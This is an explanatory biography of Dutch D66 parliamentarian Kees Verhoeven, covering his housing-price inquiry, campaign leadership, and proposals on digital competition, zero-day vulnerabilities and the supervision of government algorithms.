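# Kees Verhoeven, Dutch member of parliament for D66 and spokesperson on digital policy

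## Who is Kees Verhoeven, and how did he reach parliament?

Kees Verhoeven (born 1976) is a Dutch politician who represented Democrats 66 (D66), a social-liberal party, in the House of Representatives (Tweede Kamer), the directly elected chamber of the Dutch parliament, from June 2010 to March 2021. He became known for his work on privacy, technology companies and algorithms. On its page for *Techvisie 2.0*, a technology policy paper he wrote, D66 describes him as a member who stood up to Google and Facebook and is known for his work on privacy and better digital government.

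Verhoeven came to parliament from a lobby for small businesses. He first covered the economy, housing and transport, and moved towards digital policy from about 2015. He also chaired a parliamentary inquiry into house prices and ran several of D66's election campaigns. At the farewell session for departing members, Khadija Arib, then Speaker of the House, counted five bills in his record, three adopted and two still pending, and seats on two committees of inquiry (minutes in Tweede Kamer, *Afscheid vertrekkende leden*, 2021).

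### How a Dutch member of parliament works

Parties win the 150 seats of the House roughly in proportion to their votes, and fill them mostly from the top of a list of candidates ranked before the election. *Lijst 6* (2012), the electoral council's (Kiesraad) list of D66 candidates for the 2012 election, has one ranking for the whole country, with Verhoeven fourth. D66 won twelve seats that year, so fourth place was comfortably high enough for a seat.

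Each voter marks one name on the list, and a candidate with enough of these preference votes can overtake people the party ranked higher. Paul Smeulders of the green party GroenLinks missed a seat in 2021 because of preference votes for his colleague Lisa Westerveld, just as he had four years earlier. But for a newcomer without a national following, the party's ranking matters most.

After an election, a party's members of parliament divide the policy subjects among themselves. In a group of ten or twelve, each member becomes the party's spokesperson on several. Members don't always get subjects that match their old profession. Maurits von Martels, a Christian Democrat farmer who had called for more farmers' sense in the House, received a portfolio other than agriculture.

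A spokesperson who wants the government to act can start with a motion, a short text in which the House asks it to do so. A motion needs a majority in the House but does not legally bind ministers. Ministers advise on it before the vote, and the House sometimes ignores their advice. For example, it adopted a motion on letting older people work more hours after the government had advised against it. An adopted motion shows that most of the House wanted something, but not that the government did it.

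An initiative note is a policy paper that a member submits for debate in the House, without the text of a law. An initiative bill is a full legislative proposal from a member instead of the government, and it has to pass both the House and the Senate (Eerste Kamer). Thom de Graaf, who led D66's list for the Senate, explained in the party's members' magazine, *Democraat februari 2015* (2015), that senators consider whether a bill is consistent, fits with basic rights and can work in practice. The process is slow enough that a bill can outlast its author's time in the House, as two of Verhoeven's did.

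### From economic geography to the small-business lobby

Most of the detail about Verhoeven's early life comes from profiles that he or his hosts supplied. The fullest is *Kees Verhoeven*, a speaker biography from the cybersecurity event ONE Conference. According to it, he was born in Utrecht and grew up in the southwestern province of Zeeland. He studied economic geography in Utrecht and did part of the degree in Madison, Wisconsin. He then taught in Antigua, Guatemala, before becoming a policy adviser at the Amsterdam Chamber of Commerce in 2002. In 2004 he moved to MKB-Nederland, the national association for small and medium-sized businesses, and in 2006 he became director of its Amsterdam branch.

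Accounts of Verhoeven's background differ in minor details. In an interview in D66's *Democraat januari 2014* (2014), he said he had worked abroad for several years, while the conference biography mentions only a stay in Guatemala, without dates. Some profiles add a later post as MKB-Nederland's regional director for North Holland, the province around Amsterdam, which the conference biography leaves out.

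Verhoeven explained these moves in an interview with Scheer (2015), *Ondernemers moeten niet altijd naar politiek wijzen*, for *Forum*, the magazine of the employers' federation VNO-NCW. He did not come from a business family. He studied during the internet bubble, did not know what he wanted to do, and eventually ended up at the Chamber of Commerce, where he liked the idea of working for local businesses somewhere between the private sector and politics. But it came to bother him that businesses had to pay for the chambers through a compulsory levy, so he left for MKB-Nederland.

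He gave a similarly practical reason for entering politics. As director in Amsterdam he found that local politicians liked his organisation's ideas but did too little with them, and he concluded that he would have to enter politics himself to get something done. D66, which he had already joined, happened to be looking for a parliamentary candidate with experience of small business. In the 2014 interview he described how council decisions had looked from his old job: a few vans stop outside a shop, workers unload fences and break open the road, and the shopkeeper can lose income.

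This was a convenient story to tell an employers' magazine five years after the event, but Verhoeven also used the interview to distance himself from his former employer. When Scheer asked whether he was an extension of MKB-Nederland, he said he certainly was not. Unlike a lobbyist, who defends an interest, he had to weigh economic interests alongside human rights, sustainability and consumer safety as a politician. When business owners complained that politicians didn't understand business, he would tell them he disagreed.

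### The 2010 election and his first portfolios

Verhoeven joined the House as D66 was recovering from its near collapse in 2006. According to *Langs de afgrond*, a history of the party, its membership grew from just under 8,500 in 2007 to more than 21,000 in 2010. D66 went from three seats to ten at the general election of 9 June 2010, whose official result is in the Staatscourant's *Proces-verbaal van de zitting van het centraal stembureau* (2010). Verhoeven won his first term in that election and took his seat on 17 June. He was re-elected in 2012 and 2017. D66 was in opposition for his first seven years in the House, until it joined the government in 2017.

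The conference biography lists his first portfolios as economic affairs, housing and transport, and his later ones as media, counter-terrorism, police, European affairs, cybersecurity and privacy. Other profiles list spatial planning and infrastructure among his early portfolios instead of transport, and place his work on European affairs, counter-terrorism and privacy after the 2017 election.

The biography gives no years for the individual portfolios. Parliamentary papers show that he was working on housing by December 2011, when the House approved a research proposal he had co-written, and still in June 2013, when it debated the result. These dates may not match his exact term as housing spokesperson. His time on economic affairs is harder to date. The *Forum* interview of September 2015 still presents him as a champion of small business, but an interview is weak evidence for when a portfolio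 started or ended.

When Scheer asked Verhoeven what he had achieved so far, he first named a ban on bundling public contracts. The ban, part of the Public Procurement Act, lets small firms bid for contracts that would be too big for them if combined. He also named net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. He defended it on the same grounds, arguing that large companies should not get priority for their data at the expense of newcomers. He said he had also been the first to press for updating laws in response to developments such as the sharing economy, work the economics minister was then carrying out. He gave himself 7.5 out of 10.

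In a farewell speech, Arib called him a driving force behind the effort against *scheefwonen*, which is when tenants stay in cheap regulated housing although their income is now too high for it. Farewell speeches tend to be generous, though, and she did not say which measures were his.

### The inquiry into house prices

The inquiry began with a short proposal for the House's own research agenda, made by Verhoeven and Jacques Monasch of the Labour Party (PvdA) in *Kosten woningbouw*. Verhoeven later credited Monasch with the initiative. They argued that neither tenants nor buyers were paying the real value of their homes. The average purchase price had risen from €233,000 in 2003 to €330,000. Housing associations were losing an average of €45,000 on each new social rental home in 2007, and researchers expected that loss to reach €85,000 by 2014. Future residents paid for everything but had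 almost no say in the building process. Monasch and Verhoeven wanted to know how much of the money went on land, what effect municipalities' pricing policies had, and who ended up with the subsidies.

The House agreed to the idea on 6 December 2011, as one of three research proposals, according to the letter in which its Speaker and clerk put forward the detailed plan (Verbeet and Biesheuvel-Vermeijden, 2012). The committee, chaired by Verhoeven, received its formal assignment on 13 March 2012 (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de tijdelijke commissie Huizenprijzen*, 2013). By June he was warning the House's leadership by letter that the work would run into 2013 (Verhoeven, *Onderzoek 'Huizenprijzen'*, 2012). The committee then lost several members because of the September election. Its final members were Verhoeven, Betty de Boer of the liberal VVD, Ed Groot of the PvdA and Raymond Knops of the Christian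 Democratic CDA (House of Representatives, *The temporary committee on house prices has presented its final report*, 2013).

Verhoeven described the committee's method in his foreword to its final report, the Tweede Kamer's *Kosten Koper* ("costs payable by the buyer", 2013). Outside researchers first compiled existing literature and figures, with separate studies of building costs and land costs. The committee then visited Almere, where people could commission their own homes, the large new district of Leidsche Rijn, and Parkstad Limburg, a region with a shrinking population. It also questioned more than eighty academics, officials, companies and other people from the field in six public sessions.

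The committee's main finding was that credit had driven the boom in house prices, which it estimated had risen by about 250 per cent between 1995 and 2008. Incomes grew and interest rates fell, as in other countries, but Dutch lenders also loosened their limits by counting second incomes in full and selling interest-only and investment mortgages. Some buyers borrowed seven times their income, or 120 per cent of the value of the house, according to the Tweede Kamer's official summary, *Samenvatting eindrapport 'Kosten koper'* (2013). People could borrow more, so they bid more, and higher prices supported larger loans.

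The committee also found that house prices mostly drove building costs. Monasch and Verhoeven had assumed the opposite in their proposal. The way builders and municipalities priced land helps to explain the finding. Under residual calculation, they start with the expected sale price of a finished house, subtract the cost of construction, and treat the remainder as the value of the land. When existing houses become more expensive, new ones can sell for more, so the land price rises and appears in the accounts as a higher cost. Verhoeven was more cautious in his foreword than the summary was. He wrote that house prices *also* influence costs, and that the extra money often bought better quality, though far from always in proportion.

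The committee held that new construction had hardly any effect on national price levels, because a year's building adds so little to the existing stock. Yet much of its criticism concerned construction, which fell in the Netherlands just as demand was climbing. In the 1990s the state had withdrawn building subsidies and deliberately kept land scarce, partly to protect green space and partly so that high proceeds could replace the subsidies. Municipalities, housing associations and developers then bargained over those proceeds, and none of them had much reason to hurry. The committee's two positions are compatible if scarcity affects prices gradually and region by region, as it argued. It also granted that scarcity had spared the country the mass vacancies that Spain and Ireland saw after the crash of 2008.

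The committee recommended that the government step in whenever borrowing grew too fast or construction kept lagging behind demand, and that the House hold a yearly debate with the minister on house prices. The House discussed the report with the committee on 20 and 27 June 2013, and the cabinet responded on 18 October in a letter from the housing minister (Minister voor Wonen en Rijksdienst, 2013). In a later House debate, Paulus Jansen of the Socialist Party complained that the minister, despite his words, had shelved nearly all the recommendations. Jansen was an opposition politician, so his verdict should be discounted somewhat, but his party had no stake in the report because it had no seat on the final committee.

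### Campaign leader

Verhoeven was also running D66's national election campaigns at the same time. His first was for the general election of September 2012, when the party grew from ten seats to twelve. In *Democraat December 2012* (2012), the party leader, Alexander Pechtold, credited the gain to Verhoeven's leadership and the efforts of many others. In 2014 Verhoeven led the campaigns for the municipal and European elections. D66 became the largest party in 39 municipalities and, for the first time in its history, won the most votes of any Dutch party in the European election. For the provincial elections of March 2015, which indirectly decide the Senate, he aimed to double the party's five senators, and D66 won ten seats.

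He relied heavily on door-to-door canvassing, which many Dutch campaigners still found embarrassing. In the 2014 interview he put the reluctance down to the campaigners themselves, since they could ring the bell, introduce themselves and ask for ten minutes, then try the next house if the person wasn't interested. He wanted local branches to choose their neighbourhoods carefully and keep repeating a few priorities, because D66 members tended to bring up a different point every time. A year later he told D66's magazine that the message had to convince a voter within two minutes. He said he had taken the job because people kept telling him that D66 had the most sensible ideas but then didn't vote for it.

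It is hard to tell how much of the party's success was due to Verhoeven. Its run of gains began with the European election of 2009, before he was in parliament, and he himself cited research in which 70 to 90 per cent of voters let national politics influence their local vote. He also admitted that, according to the party's analyses, D66 had been worse than the CDA at getting its own voters to the polls in the 2014 European election.

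According to the conference biography, Verhoeven was campaign leader five times. The party magazine records four of these, the last for the provincial elections of 2015. A fifth would have to fall between then and early 2019, when D66's *Democraat Februari 2019* (2019) names Jan Paternotte as national campaign leader. It was most likely the general election of 2017.

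## How did he become D66's voice on digital policy, and what did he propose?

Verhoeven came to digital policy through economic issues. In 2015 he defended net neutrality because it protected newcomers against large companies, and in 2019 he used much the same argument against Google and Facebook. His work broadened between those years. In 2016 D66 published his first *Techvisie* and called for a sales ban on insecure internet-connected devices. After the 2017 election he also spoke for the party on privacy, counter-terrorism and the intelligence services, so he dealt with both the companies that collect personal data and the government bodies that want access to it.

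### Two technology papers

In the first *Techvisie*, D66 called for more political attention and more public money for digitalisation. D66 wrote in *Techvisie 2.0* that it had partly achieved both in the 2017 coalition agreement. The agreement provided for a digital team at the competition authority, the Autoriteit Consument & Markt (ACM), and minimum security requirements for connected devices. Meanwhile, technological developments had made part of the 2016 analysis outdated.

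D66 filed *Techvisie 2.0* online under 2020, but the text is from early 2019. In it, Verhoeven cites a newspaper from 19 January 2019, calls for a public awareness campaign before that year's two elections, and announces a note on competition, which he submitted on 5 February.

He still began with the opportunities in business, farming, schools and health care. But he gave separate chapters to artificial intelligence, the power of the large technology companies, and digital attacks, which he thought needed more attention than in 2016. On artificial intelligence, he wanted a watchdog for algorithms. He was also more willing to intervene, and wrote that it was an error to think the market would steer digitalisation well by itself.

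Verhoeven opposed laws against disinformation because the government would end up deciding what was true. He also rejected upload filters, which check material for copyright infringement before it goes online, and any weakening of encryption for the police. He called the Dutch cookie law a justified initiative that had failed, and he granted that some criticism of the technology companies was far-fetched.

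### Data and competition

In *Techvisie 2.0*, Verhoeven explained why he preferred competition law to three alternatives. The government could treat platforms as utilities, for example by regulating Google's search engine or offering a public version of Facebook without personalised advertising. He didn't rule this out, but he wanted to try other measures before the state took over companies' work or interfered with private property. The government could also give platforms a duty of care like that of banks, which he found hard to turn into policy. The third option was one large data law, which he thought unworkable because data, like money, plays a part in almost everything. He considered privacy rules, copyright and a digital tax useful, but thought they treated the symptoms and left the companies' market power intact.

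He set out the problem in his *Initiatiefnota van het lid Verhoeven over mededinging in de digitale economie* (2019). Before a competition authority can act against abuse of a dominant position, it has to establish which market a company is in. The usual method, the SSNIP test, is to consider whether customers would go elsewhere if the price rose slightly and stayed up. The services they would switch to belong to the same market. But a search engine is free to its users, so a 5 per cent increase leaves the price at zero and the test can't show which services they would switch to.

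Takeovers caused a similar problem. Companies had to notify the authorities of a merger if their turnover was above a threshold, but a young company can have many users and hardly any turnover. Verhoeven's example was WhatsApp, which Facebook bought in 2014 for 19 billion dollars without having to report the purchase in several EU countries. The European Commission did examine the takeover at Facebook's request and approved it, which weakens the example, but the case still shows that turnover is a poor measure of what a buyer is getting.

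Verhoeven wanted the authorities to look at the value of the deal and to count data as an asset. He also wanted them to treat data as an "essential facility", something competitors cannot do without, so that a supervisor could force its owner to share it. He acknowledged that rivals could profit from someone else's investment, companies could lose trade secrets, and people's personal data could reach firms they had no relationship with. He still thought the case for compulsory sharing was stronger.

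Verhoeven proposed raising the maximum fine from 10 to 25 per cent of annual turnover, and to 50 per cent for a repeat offence. After a third breach, the company would have to leave the European internal market. A company could be broken up only if nothing milder would end the abuse, and he wanted the ACM to have that power too.

He was less clear about his proposed ceiling of 50 per cent on market share. He seems to want to keep large platforms below it altogether in the body of the note, but in the decisions he put to the House, the ceiling applies to mergers, and a company already above it faces an investigation into whether it won its share fairly. The difference matters for a company like Google, which by his figure had about 90 per cent of the market for mobile search.

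The VVD, which governed with D66, thought his argument was leading towards breaking up companies, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2019). Its members argued that regulators could already do a lot by using existing rules more inventively, which would be quicker than changing a European treaty. Verhoeven replied that breaking up companies was not a goal in itself and that he expected authorities to intervene in proportion. He agreed that they should build up expertise under the current law, but said the law still fell short. He added that the Netherlands need not wait for Europe, since Germany had modernised its own competition law in 2017.

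It was a good answer on national law. On break-ups he sounded milder than in his note, which opens with the American government forcing Standard Oil and AT&T to split up. (The Socialist Party pointed out that he had the dates wrong: Standard Oil was in 1911 and AT&T only in 1982.)

Mona Keijzer, the state secretary for economic affairs, had already given the government's view in May, in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (2019). She accepted much of the note's analysis of the problem but rejected most of its harsher proposals. In December, Verhoeven's party colleague Sjoerd Sjoerdsma and two other members, Moorlag and Buitenweg, tried to save part of the note with a motion, the *Gewijzigde motie van het lid Sjoerdsma c.s* (2019).

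| Verhoeven's proposal | Keijzer's answer, May 2019 | Motion of December 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the EU treaty articles on competition | No, revise the Commission's guidelines | Press the Commission for new guidelines |
| Count data and deal value in merger control | Yes, at European level | Modernise Dutch merger control |
| General duty to share data | No, only targeted duties | Data sharing that helps small firms |
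| Supervisors' access to data and algorithms | Existing powers cover this | Included |
| No mergers above 50 per cent market share | No | Not named |
| Fines of 25 and 50 per cent, then exclusion | No | Not named |
| Power for the ACM to break up companies | Such powers already exist | Not named |

Keijzer opposed the ceiling, arguing that a large company that buys a very small one, or one it doesn't compete with, will rarely harm competition and may have the money to improve the product. She argued that a fixed limit would also discourage companies from growing, and that exclusion would hurt the shops that reach their customers through a platform.

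At the debate on 16 December, Sjoerdsma complained that she kept pointing to Brussels although she was also responsible for Dutch competition law (Tweede Kamer, *Verslag van een notaoverleg*, 2020). Kathalijne Buitenweg of GroenLinks supported the note but doubted whether data sharing would solve much, since the data would still be in private hands, just more of them. This seems to me the better criticism of the two main remedies, because a rival with a copy of Google's data still lacks Google's users.

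The harsher proposals went no further, while Keijzer pursued her own plan for a European supervisor that could impose duties in advance on "gatekeepers", platforms that businesses and consumers can hardly avoid. The European Union adopted rules of this kind in the Digital Markets Act in 2022. Under the act, repeat offenders can be fined up to 20 per cent of turnover, and companies that keep breaking the rules can be forced to sell parts of their business. The act is closer to Verhoeven's note than Keijzer's letter was, but there is little reason to credit him with it. Martijn Snoep, the chairman of the ACM, told members of the House in September 2019 that the idea of advance duties came from Keijzer.

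### The zero-day bill

A zero-day is a software flaw that the maker doesn't know about and so has had zero days to repair. Police and intelligence services can use such flaws to break into a suspect's devices, but only until someone fixes them. Verhoeven called this a paradox in *Techvisie 2.0*, because organisations meant to provide security could make the internet less safe.

Suppose the police learn of a flaw in a popular phone that lets them read a suspect's messages. Doctors, ministers and millions of others have the same flaw in their phones, and a criminal gang or a foreign state may find it too. If the police report it, the maker can repair everyone's phone, but the police will probably lose their access. Keeping it secret lets them go on following the suspect but leaves all the other users exposed. Whether they should report it may depend on how serious the crime is, whether they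 can follow the suspect another way, and how likely someone else is to find the flaw.

Verhoeven cited the real case of WannaCry, the ransomware that spread worldwide in May 2017. It used a flaw that the American National Security Agency had discovered and kept secret until a group of hackers obtained it. Microsoft had released a fix two months before the attack, but many organisations hadn't installed it. If the agency had reported the flaw earlier, they would have had more time to do so, though this would not have protected those that never update.

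The United States already had a procedure in which several departments decide together whether to use or report a flaw. The Dutch intelligence services had a policy rule for this, but according to Verhoeven it did not cover the police and the armed forces. In July 2019 he submitted a bill, the *Wet Zerodays Afwegingsproces*, that would require the government, each time it used a flaw, to weigh whether to tell the maker. A separate body at the National Cyber Security Centre would make this assessment. In June 2020 he added a deadline through the Tweede Kamer's *Nota van wijziging* (2020). The government would have to disclose a flaw or take a formal decision on it within four weeks of learning about it, and the body could extend this period once.

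The digital rights group Bits of Freedom (2019) objected that too much of the procedure was in the explanatory notes instead of the law. It couldn't tell, for instance, whether the technical experts would belong to the new body or to the agency that wanted to keep the flaw secret. This matters because an agency that supplies the technical assessment can strongly influence the decision. The deadline was an improvement, but it left this question open.

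Members of the VVD and the CDA, both coalition partners of D66, submitted a motion about improving the existing framework, apparently preferring this to a new law, according to the Tweede Kamer's debate record, *Initiatiefwetsvoorstel-Verhoeven Wet Zerodays Afwegingsproces*. Verhoeven argued that a law was needed because the existing rule didn't cover everyone. Buitenweg wanted one framework for all government services that use zero-days, which was close to Verhoeven's position.

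The House began debating the bill in June 2020 and continued in September and October. The cabinet did not send its position on the amended text until 3 February 2021, six weeks before the election, in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de ministers van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2021). The bill had not become law when Verhoeven left the House.

### Who should be in charge of digital policy?

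In early 2019, three members of the government shared responsibility for digital affairs: one for the digital economy, one for security and one for digital government. Responsibility was also divided in the House, where each committee occasionally dealt with a digital subject and none had an overview.

Verhoeven's first choice was a Digital Authority directly under the prime minister, modelled on the British government's chief scientific adviser. It would cover all three fields and digital ethics. His fallback was a minister for digital affairs in the next cabinet. He said an authority under the prime minister might not suit the Netherlands, where ministers run their own departments and prime ministers seldom take charge of a subject themselves. He also knew that a minister who only coordinates can usually enforce little.

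He proposed that the House set up a standing committee on digital affairs, comparable to the one on European affairs, before the end of the parliamentary term. He also wanted a research office to inform parties about technology, as an existing office did for the budget.

The House first set up a temporary committee on the digital future to find out how parliament could get a better grip on digitalisation. Buitenweg chaired it, and Verhoeven was a member. Verhoeven chaired the hearing of 30 September 2019, which the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een rondetafelgesprek* (2019) records. Snoep told the members that fines often came three or four years after the offence, which supported Verhoeven's complaint about slow supervision. But Snoep also said that drastic steps such as breaking up companies called for a slow and calm approach. When he described how the ACM was adapting its guidance on misleading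 consumers online, Verhoeven remarked that the underlying law stayed the same. Snoep agreed, so the example fit poorly with Verhoeven's argument that the laws themselves needed changing.

The temporary committee recommended a standing committee in May 2020, and the House established one after the election of March 2021. This is the clearest case of a Verhoeven proposal being adopted, although he shared the work with members of several parties and left before the new committee started. He had also asked for a minister, but the next cabinet, which took office in January 2022, had a lower-ranking state secretary for digitalisation, Alexandra van Huffelen of D66.

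### Privacy in government

In February 2017 D66, then in opposition, voted against a new intelligence act that allowed the services to intercept internet traffic in bulk from cables. Opponents called it the *sleepwet*, or dragnet law. Eight months later the party joined a government that would carry it out. The coalition agreement ruled out arbitrary mass collection of people's data and brought forward the law's evaluation, and D66 accepted the act on those terms.

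As spokesperson on both privacy and the intelligence services, Verhoeven had to defend this during the campaign for the advisory referendum of 21 March 2018. The newspaper *AD* called it his *kloteklus*, roughly a rotten job. Voters rejected the act by 49.4 to 46.5 per cent, and the rest cast blank votes. The government kept the act but promised tighter rules, including a requirement that interception be as targeted as possible.

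Critics faulted D66 for changing its position. They also objected that its interior minister, Kajsa Ollongren, was abolishing the advisory referendum at the time, although the party had long favoured referendums. The safeguards were real, but the law kept the powers D66 had voted against. Verhoeven's zero-day bill, announced at the end of that year, would have legally limited another of the services' powers.

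The coronavirus app of 2020 caused D66 less difficulty as a governing party. In April the health ministry tested seven apps in public over a single weekend and dropped them all. The Data Protection Authority said the plans were too unclear to judge. The ministry then built its own app, CoronaMelder, which warned people who had been near someone infected. Phones exchanged random codes over Bluetooth, the ministry published the source code, and a temporary law prohibited anyone from making others use the app. This approach fitted the demands in *Techvisie 2.0* that the government examine the privacy effects of new technology at once and limit its use strictly to its intended purpose. But the app ran on software from Apple and Google, two of the companies whose power Verhoeven wanted to reduce.

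## What supervision of algorithms did he ask for, and what came of it?

Verhoeven wanted algorithms to be checked, and corrected where necessary, by someone outside the organisation using them. In 2018 he asked the government to publish its algorithms. He added a call for a watchdog in *Techvisie 2.0* and was still arguing for one in December 2020, three months before he left the House. The Netherlands got an algorithm supervisor in 2023, but it was much weaker than the one he had described, and there is little evidence that he brought it about.

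### Invest, regulate, redistribute

Verhoeven gave his general view in the chapter on artificial intelligence in D66's *Techvisie 2.0*. He argued that Europe was falling behind China and the United States, that algorithms could violate people's rights, and that in the longer term machines might take jobs and divide society. He called for investment, regulation and redistribution in response.

He wanted enough university places for 1,000 AI students a year, and eventually half a billion euros a year for research. The House had just rejected a D66 proposal for 25 million. He listed options for redistribution, including higher taxes on capital, a basic income and giving workers part-ownership of machines, but did not choose between them. He thought a well-known Oxford estimate, that 47 per cent of American jobs could disappear, was too pessimistic.

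Verhoeven wrote that the debate on technology and ethics had mostly been about privacy, while algorithms could also affect equal treatment, freedom and access to the courts. He wanted audits, and a right to correction and compensation. If someone objected to a government decision made with an algorithm, a human should always be able to reconsider it. The watchdog he wanted would cover both the government and companies with a large effect on society. It would check their algorithms and the data behind them, assess the consequences for people and step in where needed.

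He also wanted to require that algorithms be explainable. Officials can trace a decision through rules that people wrote, but a learning system derives its own rules from data, and even its makers may not know why it reached a particular result. Verhoeven acknowledged this difficulty in a footnote and wrote that it should count in deciding whether to use such an algorithm at all, though he didn't say how heavily.

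In *Onderzoek Toezicht op het gebruik van algoritmen door de overheid*, a study for the interior ministry, Frissen, van Eck and Drouen (2019) drew on an interview with the AI researcher Tom Heskes to describe how far algorithmic models can be explained. It is usually impossible to explain in detail how the data and the learning method produced a model, but once the model exists, its users can explain which inputs matter most, how accurate it is and what bias remains.

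Verhoeven also considered machines that surpass people in everything. He called this purely theoretical, though the laws of nature did not rule it out. He argued that politicians did not need to consider it as long as science could not show how and when it would happen. He wanted to put doom scenarios in perspective but thought the uncertainty mattered. In another footnote, he acknowledged that a self-learning system might pursue an innocent goal at humanity's expense.

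This view was fairly common in 2019, but he was stricter here than about jobs. Because nobody knew how fast AI would take over human tasks, he wanted politicians to prepare for several scenarios. He could have made the same argument about machines that surpass people.

### The motions of 2018

In the House, Verhoeven first sought disclosure. After a committee debate on big data on 30 May 2018, he submitted two motions, which are recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Big data en de bescherming van persoonsgegevens*.

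In the first, with Buitenweg and Michiel van Nispen of the Socialist Party, he asked the government to aim to publish the workings and source code of algorithms that considerably affected citizens, along with information about the data they used. If the government had weighty reasons to keep an algorithm secret, he asked it to have experts check the algorithm for unintended discrimination and to publish the result.

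Sander Dekker, the VVD minister for legal protection, objected that dishonest taxpayers could adjust their returns if they knew how the tax office chose which ones to check. He also expected an enormous amount of work. Verhoeven had proposed the audits for exactly such cases, which weakened the first objection. Dekker did offer to write a letter on the subject and look into a quality test for secret algorithms, and Verhoeven agreed to postpone the motion.

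The second motion, with Buitenweg, was about SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie), which combined data from different government bodies to find people who might be committing fraud, such as benefit fraud. They wanted the government to disclose SyRI's data and methods and have the system audited. Dekker said SyRI was a colleague's responsibility and asked Verhoeven to hold this motion over too. Verhoeven was reluctant because the issue had dragged on for so long, and he made no promise.

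Civil society groups won a case against the SyRI legislation in February 2020, when a court in The Hague ruled that it violated the right to private life, partly because outsiders could not check how the system worked. Verhoeven had correctly identified this lack of outside scrutiny as a problem.

During the 2018 debate, Jan Middendorp of the VVD said the Netherlands would of course never use algorithms that discriminate by skin colour. Verhoeven replied that he was sure the VVD did not want this, and asked whether the party would help find out if existing formulas were doing so unintentionally. Middendorp said any such discrimination should stop, but that it was more important to write algorithms without it.

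### From disclosure to supervision

A year later, on 29 May 2019, Verhoeven and Harry van der Molen of the CDA, another governing party, submitted what became known as motion 610 (Verhoeven and Van der Molen (2019), in *Motie van de leden Verhoeven en Van der Molen*). They asked for a guideline on government algorithms that could seriously affect civil rights. The guideline was to include an impact analysis of both the algorithm and its data, and rules on disclosure. They also asked for a proposal on supervision.

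Both requests were narrower than *Techvisie 2.0*, which D66 had finished three months earlier. They covered only the government, while *Techvisie 2.0* had also included companies. The two members also did not say who would supervise or whether the supervisor could intervene.

The House adopted the motion on 18 June, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Stemming motie Digitale Overheid* (2019). Ten parties holding 110 of the 150 seats voted for it: D66, the CDA, the PVV, GroenLinks, the Socialist Party, the PvdA, the Party for the Animals, 50PLUS, the SGP and DENK. The VVD, the ChristenUnie and Forum voor Democratie voted against, so the four governing parties split evenly.

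On 10 September the two members followed up with motion 632, a second *Motie van de leden Verhoeven en Van der Molen* (Verhoeven and Van der Molen, 2019). They wrote that the government did not have a good view of all the algorithms public bodies were using, and should therefore make those bodies report the intrusive ones. They added that the House had already called for independent supervision, although the word "independent" does not appear in motion 610. The House adopted this motion as well.

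By then Verhoeven had asked for four different instruments:

| Instrument | What it involves | Where he asked for it |
|---|---|---|
| Impact analysis | An agency looks for possible harm before it uses an algorithm | Motion 610 |
| Disclosure | The agency publishes information about the algorithm and its data | First motion of 2018, motion 610 |
| Supervision | An outside body checks the algorithm | *Techvisie 2.0*, motion 610 |
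| Reporting duty | The agency notifies the supervisor of an intrusive algorithm | Motion 632 |

### The case against a watchdog

The interior ministry commissioned the study by Frissen and colleagues in response to Verhoeven's motion 610 and to an initiative note and a motion by Middendorp. The study is the best-documented effect of Verhoeven's motion, but its advice went against what he had asked for. Dutch academics had already recommended a check on the government's automated decisions in 2000 and 2003, so his idea was not entirely new.

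Frissen and colleagues found no legal gaps. An algorithm is a means of carrying out a public task, so whoever supervises the task can also examine the algorithm, and the existing supervisors had enough powers to investigate. The researchers advised against a separate supervisor for now and suggested reconsidering after two years. Its judgements would not bind other supervisors, so an agency might get conflicting verdicts on the same algorithm.

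But they also found that none of the supervisors was investigating government algorithms systematically. Most were still exploring the subject and deciding how to approach it. This weakens their advice somewhat. If several bodies had the power to investigate and none did so regularly, the problem may be that none was responsible for doing so, rather than a lack of powers.

They had good arguments against the reporting duty. It was unclear what "intrusive" meant, and whether it covered the system that helps decide when to close the Maeslant storm surge barrier, which uses no personal data. The effect of an algorithm also depends on what officials do with the result. And a register could give false reassurance. Under an earlier privacy law, organisations had to register their processing of personal data. Nobody checked whether the processing was legal, but organisations and citizens took registration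 as approval.

Instead, Frissen and colleagues wanted to require agencies to assess an algorithm's impact before using it. If risks remained, the agency would have to consult its supervisor before going ahead. They also recommended regular outside audits. They agreed with Verhoeven on impact assessments and disagreed mainly about a new body and a register.

A more basic objection is that many of these algorithms are meant to sort people. A fraud model that gave everyone the same score would be useless, so a model that selects some groups more often than others is not necessarily unfair. A supervisor therefore has to judge which distinctions are acceptable.

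*Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), a report by the Dutch national audit office (Algemene Rekenkamer), gives an example of how sorting can go wrong. Suppose officials used to look especially hard for benefit claimants who secretly lived with a partner, and an agency trains a model on the old cases. The model will be good at predicting this kind of fraud because the data contain so much of it. If mostly women commit it, officials will check women more often and so catch more of them, even if men commit just as much fraud of other kinds.

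### Verhoeven's replies

Verhoeven answered most of these objections in a debate with Dekker on 10 December 2020, recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een algemeen overleg* (2021). He asked why the watchdog was taking so long and listed cases in which the government had used data illegally, including SyRI and the tax office's system for flagging fraud. He also gave examples of algorithms that portrayed vulnerable groups negatively. The probation service had tried to predict reoffending from postcodes, and the police in Roermond had used ethnicity and nationality.

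Dekker began with the benefits of algorithms, such as recognising skin cancer and tracing child abuse images. Verhoeven called this a false contrast, because he supported those uses too. He objected to innocent people coming under suspicion because of a group profile instead of anything in their own case.

This is his best answer to the argument about sorting, but it applies even to accurate and unbiased profiles, since they also treat people as members of a group. He did not explain how an agency that cannot check everyone should choose whom to check. The audit office noted that when the benefits office stopped using its risk model in 2020, checking claims took more staff.

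Dekker also argued that the European privacy regulation (GDPR) and Dutch administrative law already regulated algorithms. Verhoeven pointed to a bill on data sharing between public bodies and private partners that the House had debated three days earlier. He said it relied so heavily on a GDPR exception that the exception was almost becoming the rule. Dekker, who had helped submit the bill, replied that the GDPR allows parliaments to make such laws, in this case to fight organised crime.

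Dekker made much the same argument about the watchdog itself as Frissen and colleagues. The Data Protection Authority already supervised algorithms that process personal data, and the financial regulator supervised those that process financial data. He asked whether the Authority would be left with only processing on paper if a new body took over all algorithms. He saw no added value in a watchdog for now but did not rule one out, and he hoped the legal framework would be clearer within one or two years.

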